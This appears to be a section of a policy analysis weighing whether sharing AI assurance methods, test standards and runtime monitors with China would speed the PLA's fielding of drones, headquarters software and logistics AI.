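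The benefit of sharing should be measured against what the rival would have achieved alone. If Chinese engineers would work out a test method in 18 months and foreign help cuts that to 6, the PLA gains at most 12 months' use of the method. It gains less if the method needs a test range that won't be ready within those 6 months. If the range is due in 12 months, the PLA could start using the method after 12 months with help and 18 without, a gain of 6 months. If the range is three years away, the PLA gains nothing, because its engineers would have worked out the method by then anyway.

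### Methods that improve the system

Some assurance methods change the system itself. To make a target recognizer more robust, engineers can search for small changes to a picture that make it mistake a tank for a bus, add the altered pictures to the training data with the right label, and retrain the recognizer. They can also have the software estimate its own uncertainty, for example by training five networks from different random starting points and letting the drone attack only when all five agree. Suppose the drone would misidentify 10 of 100 vehicles, and the networks disagree about 15, including 8 of those 10. The drone then acts on 85 identifications, of which 2 are wrong, so its error rate falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent. But it also ignores 7 vehicles it would have identified correctly.

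Assurance methods make AI more reliable, and they are hard to share without also improving the raw performance of a rival's models. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to earn better ratings. The same procedure can teach a model to avoid dangerous answers or to repeat Communist Party ideology.

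Researchers have published the basic methods and free software for using them. The tacit part is knowing how far to alter the pictures and how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness, which a laboratory with enough chips and pictures can learn by trial and error. Chinese researchers also have direct contact with the people who develop such methods. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety papers and has stayed ahead since, though Americans write most of their papers without foreign partners.

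### Methods that measure the system

Knowledge of test design, statistics and simulator validation would help a rival that lacks evidence about how reliable its systems are. Much of this knowledge is already public. The US Department of Defense has cleared its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) for unlimited release. Fxbaogao, a Chinese report-sharing site, lists the guidebook under a Chinese title and dates it 27 February 2025, the month it came out. The listing shows that Chinese readers can get the guidebook, but it doesn't show that PLA evaluators follow it.

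China is also writing its own standards. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), a professional society, issued four relevant ones within ten weeks in 2025. *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) came out on 12 September. *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025) followed on 29 September and sets out a process for testing unmanned systems that sense, decide and act together. On 20 November, CICC issued *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* (2025), which covers how to make such systems easier to test, and *Technical requirements for functional safety of complex intelligent systems* (2025).

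By 2022, the Chinese writers Bresnick studied had called for test standards for drone swarms. A society has since issued such a standard, but organizations adopt it voluntarily, and its existence does not show that any test range applies it.

Chinese researchers closer to military testing publish too. *Recent Progress of AI-Based Intelligent Air-Confrontation Technology Test and Verification Framework* (2025) reviews ways to test AI for air combat. It comes from the Chinese Flight Test Establishment and Northwestern Polytechnical University, and appeared in an English-language journal. In *Discussion on the Test of Intelligent Equipment System*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for strategies to test groups of intelligent weapons, which can behave in ways that no single weapon does. Their listed address is in Jiuquan, a city best known for its rocket launch center.

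*Construction of Intelligent Equipment Capability Evaluation System* (Peng, Ni and colleagues, 2025) may be the most revealing of these articles. The team, which includes members of two PLA units and the Naval University of Engineering, proposed a new evaluation system because it saw shortcomings in the current one. People who propose a new method have a reason to find fault with the old one, but the article is still recent evidence that some people inside the PLA consider its assessments inadequate and are trying to improve them.

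Validating a simulator takes real flights and experience as well as a published method. Suppose evaluators fly 50 real sorties and repeat them in simulation. The drone fails five times in each, but the real failures all happen in fog and the simulated ones all in bright sun. The totals match even though the simulator hasn't reproduced the real failures. Comparing failures one by one is easy to teach, but it requires the real flights, and deciding which conditions to fly in takes experience.

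The PLA is short of such experience. Euronews (2026) reports that Bresnick and another analyst, O'Donnell, concluded that its AI-assisted weapons rely on combat simulations. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, which appears to be the full text of the test practices from the CNAS dialogue, acknowledges that evaluators may have few chances to collect data on military targets and may have to add synthetic data.

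Assurance knowledge barely exists for the most ambitious headquarters software, which uses AI agents. An AI agent is a model with memory and tools that carries out a task in many steps. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented test practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them. Agents weaken all eight. One assumption is that the system stays the same after the test, but an agent that remembers past work can behave differently a week later even if nobody has updated it. Another is that testers can specify the inputs, but an agent chooses its own sources. Trials of an agent can therefore satisfy every rule without showing how it will behave in the field.

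Richard and colleagues think that if the methods mature, evaluators can still support narrower claims, for example that an agent stays within a defined mission or obeys fixed limits while it runs. Some evidence will come only from monitoring the agent in service. The United States faces the same problem because it launched its own Agent Network for battle management in June 2026. If it doesn't have a proven way to test such software, it can't give one to China.

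### Methods that limit the system in use

A monitor is a separate, simpler program that watches the main one and can overrule it. If an attack drone selects a vehicle outside its permitted area, the monitor blocks the attack and a fallback mode flies the drone home. In the article CSET carries, Imbrie and Kania suggested failsafe mechanisms and supervisory algorithms as topics for American, Chinese and Russian experts.

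Monitors relieve a reliability shortfall by making failures less harmful, even if the recognizer fails as often as before, and this can change a decision about fielding. The cautious state is 60 percent confident in its drone but requires 80 percent, because a bad drone would do four times as much harm as a good one does good. If a monitor cuts the harm until it equals the benefit, the threshold falls to 50 percent and the state fields the drone. If the monitor also halves the drone's benefit by keeping it out of many places, the threshold is 67 percent and the state still waits.

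Help with monitors could therefore speed up a cautious military more than a manual on test design would. The basic idea is simple and public, and CICC's functional safety standard suggests that Chinese engineers are working on related problems. But building a good monitor takes a lot of engineering for each weapon. An area limit, for example, works only if the drone can determine its position, which is difficult when an enemy is jamming satellite navigation. A foreign partner who shared a design that works under jamming would be giving away that engineering as well as the safety principle.

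### Institutions

Independent testers, shared standards and honest incident reports help provide evidence and build trust. Officers have more reason to believe a test result if the tester gains nothing from a pass, and they can use reports of earlier failures to judge when to be careful.

China has some practice with this on the civilian side. The RAND commentary noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, and suggested that the United States could learn from that experience. But Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at a consulting firm, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that make major AI companies report serious incidents. If he is right, China's existing rules are not yet enough to support an alert channel between the two countries. They are also weak evidence of whether a brigade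 would report a swarm that crashed, given the pressure on officers to send good news.

Institutional practice is the hardest kind of assurance knowledge to absorb. A foreign adviser can quickly explain why a test office should not answer to the general whose program it is testing, but the PLA would still have to give the office the power to stop that program and protect staff who used that power.

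### What is left to share

Chinese engineers therefore have access to most of the general principles, and some contribute to the literature. The first half of Premise 5, that the rival does not already have the knowledge, is weak for anything that can be written in a handbook.

The argument that assurance knowledge would help a rival is stronger for unpublished experience. American evaluators could supply records of how their systems failed, a simulator they have checked against real flights, or months of work alongside their Chinese counterparts. A list of 50 conditions that defeated an American target recognizer might save Chinese testers years of searching. The list would also show the PLA how to defeat the American recognizer, which gives the United States a second reason to keep it secret.

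### Can a state share safety alone?

The RAND commentary advises caution about technical cooperation, even on general AI research. Some safety methods, such as human feedback, may improve performance directly. Others can be repurposed, as when an evaluation of a model's hacking skills helps to train those skills. Research into how neural networks work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs. The commentary adds that militaries are more likely to use AI that is more dependable, but it might still be unreliable enough to start a crisis. US officials once withheld nuclear safety locks from Pakistan because they feared that having the locks would lead it to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

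RAND acknowledges the objection that China's researchers would discover most of this anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress accelerates. This argument is stronger for methods that go straight into software, such as robust training, than for methods that require a test range. If an army needs three years to build its ranges, learning how to use them six months late won't delay it.

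RAND would rather have the two countries discuss nontechnical topics, such as risk management and incident reporting, than technical ones. But nontechnical topics may be riskier when an army already has the methods, because advice on running an honest test office could help it more than another algorithm. RAND concedes that some nontechnical topics could also help China "drive faster", in its analogy of seatbelts and brakes. One argument for RAND's ranking is that institutions are slow to change, and advice an army can't absorb carries little risk.

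Bucknall and colleagues are more optimistic about some areas of cooperation. They considered whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival in particular, expose secrets, or let a partner do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judged two areas less risky than the others, namely methods for verifying claims, such as how much computing power a developer used, and protocols that record what both sides already know.

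They rated shared infrastructure and evaluations as riskier. Evaluators look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and the methods they find can make it more capable. Telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers now build that instruction into some reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives a developer a score to aim for.

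A protocol can speed up fielding even if it contains nothing new. A procurement officer who is afraid to approve a drone may feel safer if he can cite a standard that American experts also signed. Bucknall and colleagues recognize that safety work can make systems more suitable for deployment, but they argue for protocols on the grounds that protocols transfer little new knowledge. Their position still holds, mostly because China now has its own standards to cite, so an American signature would add only some prestige.

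Wallin and Reddie argue in Lawfare that scholars can publish a way to test a neural network without revealing how engineers trained it. The same kind of network may read medical scans or sort intelligence, so a test developed for one use can often serve another. They point out that AI companies publish safety research while closely guarding their training data and model designs, but acknowledge that safety and capability work often overlap.

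The United States could explain many of its tests without explaining its weapons. But the original warning was that a rival could use the tests on its own weapons, and methods that work on any neural network would work on a Chinese target recognizer. That generality is also a reason to share the tests, because if a test for medical software also works on weapons, the PLA can learn it from medical journals. Keeping it out of a military dialogue would then deny China very little, and the United States would lose a chance to prevent accidents.

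*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda by scientists from several countries, likewise says that some safety advances offer "minimal competitive edge" and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. The comparison fits civilian AI better than weapons. A crash can scare passengers away from both companies' aircraft, but a military may welcome an enemy missile's failure unless it starts a war.

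### Three systems, five bottlenecks

How much assurance knowledge would help also depends on the system and on what is holding it back. The table shows the likely effects, which are judged rather than measured. Every row except the last assumes a cautious state. "Performance" means moderately better results under expected conditions, but no reduction in failures. "Numbers" means how many drones are in service, or how many headquarters and depots use the software.

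| System and bottleneck | Assurance: date | Assurance: numbers | Assurance: quality | Performance: date | Performance: numbers | Performance: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, reliability | Earlier if engineers can fix the faults | More | Better | Same | Same | Better |
| Drone, evidence | Earlier | More | Slightly better | Same or later | Same | Better |
| Drone, trust | Same | Same | Slightly better | Same | Same | Better |
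| Drone, data | Slightly earlier | Slightly more | Slightly better | Same | Same | Better |
| Drone, networks | Earlier | More | Same | Same | Same | Better |
| Headquarters, reliability | Slightly earlier | Slightly more | Better | Same | Same | Better |
| Headquarters, evidence | Slightly earlier | Slightly more | Slightly better | Same or later | Same | Better |
| Headquarters, trust | Same | Same | Slightly better | Same | Same | Better |
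| Headquarters, data | Same or later | Same | Better | Same | Same | Slightly better |
| Headquarters, chips | Same | Same | Slightly better | Same | Same or fewer | Better |
| Logistics, reliability | Slightly earlier | Slightly more | Better | Slightly earlier | Slightly more | Better |
| Logistics, evidence | Slightly earlier | Slightly more | Slightly better | Same | Same | Better |
| Logistics, trust | Same | Same | Slightly better | Same | Same | Better |
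| Logistics, data | Slightly earlier | Slightly more | Better | Same | Same | Slightly better |
| Logistics, networks | Same | Same | Slightly better | Same | Same | Better |
| Drone, bold state | Same | Fewer or slightly more | Better | Same | Same | Better |

Assurance knowledge is most clearly useful to a rival when its drone works but nobody can prove that it does. Better-designed trials let the rival field the drone sooner, whereas a better algorithm may delay fielding because the new version needs its own trials.

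A big enough performance gain could still bring the date forward, since a more useful drone justifies more risk. In the example where the harm is four times the benefit, raising the benefit by 20 percent lowers the threshold only from 80 to 77 percent. For the threshold to fall to the 60 percent confidence the cautious state already has, the benefit would have to rise to about 2.7 times its original level.

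The ranking reverses when data is scarce. Knowing which pictures to collect then helps a little, but a better algorithm helps more because it makes every drone in service more useful. An algorithm that learned equally well from half as many pictures would help most, because it would reduce the amount of data needed.

Headquarters software has a different data problem. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Chinese researchers found that Llama, an American model, was trained mostly on general text and lacked sufficient knowledge of military strategy. Tests can reveal such gaps but don't supply the text needed to fill them. Tests may also reveal that readiness reports are false, and a cautious headquarters would then delay the software. A depot can correct false records more easily, because its staff can recount the spare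 parts.

When networks limit the drone, assurance helps because it can replace some of the missing bandwidth. It can't replace chips, and a better headquarters model may need more of them. A military with 100 chips can equip 25 headquarters if each needs four, but only 20 if a better model needs five. Probasco and colleagues point out that the PLA uses Chinese language models trained on American processors, so part of any performance gain may depend on foreign chips.

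Neither kind of help does much to speed deployment when leaders distrust the software on principle. South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* describes a virtual commander with supreme authority over PLA forces in computer war games. Its developers confine it to a laboratory at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College. According to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the two leaders agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If Xi means to keep that promise, neither better test results nor a better strategy algorithm will put the virtual commander in charge of real troops.

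For logistics software, help with performance is hard to distinguish from help with reliability. A program that forecasts broken gearboxes more accurately is also more reliable, so a performance gain makes reliability less of an obstacle. Proving that the program is reliable takes little effort, so foreign help with testing might save only a few weeks.

The bold state fields its drones whether or not anyone can show that they work, so assurance knowledge changes which designs it keeps and how good they are, but not when it fields them. A performance gain would also improve the drones without changing that date. Whether it improved them more than assurance knowledge would depend on the size of the gain and on how many of the drones were bad to begin with.
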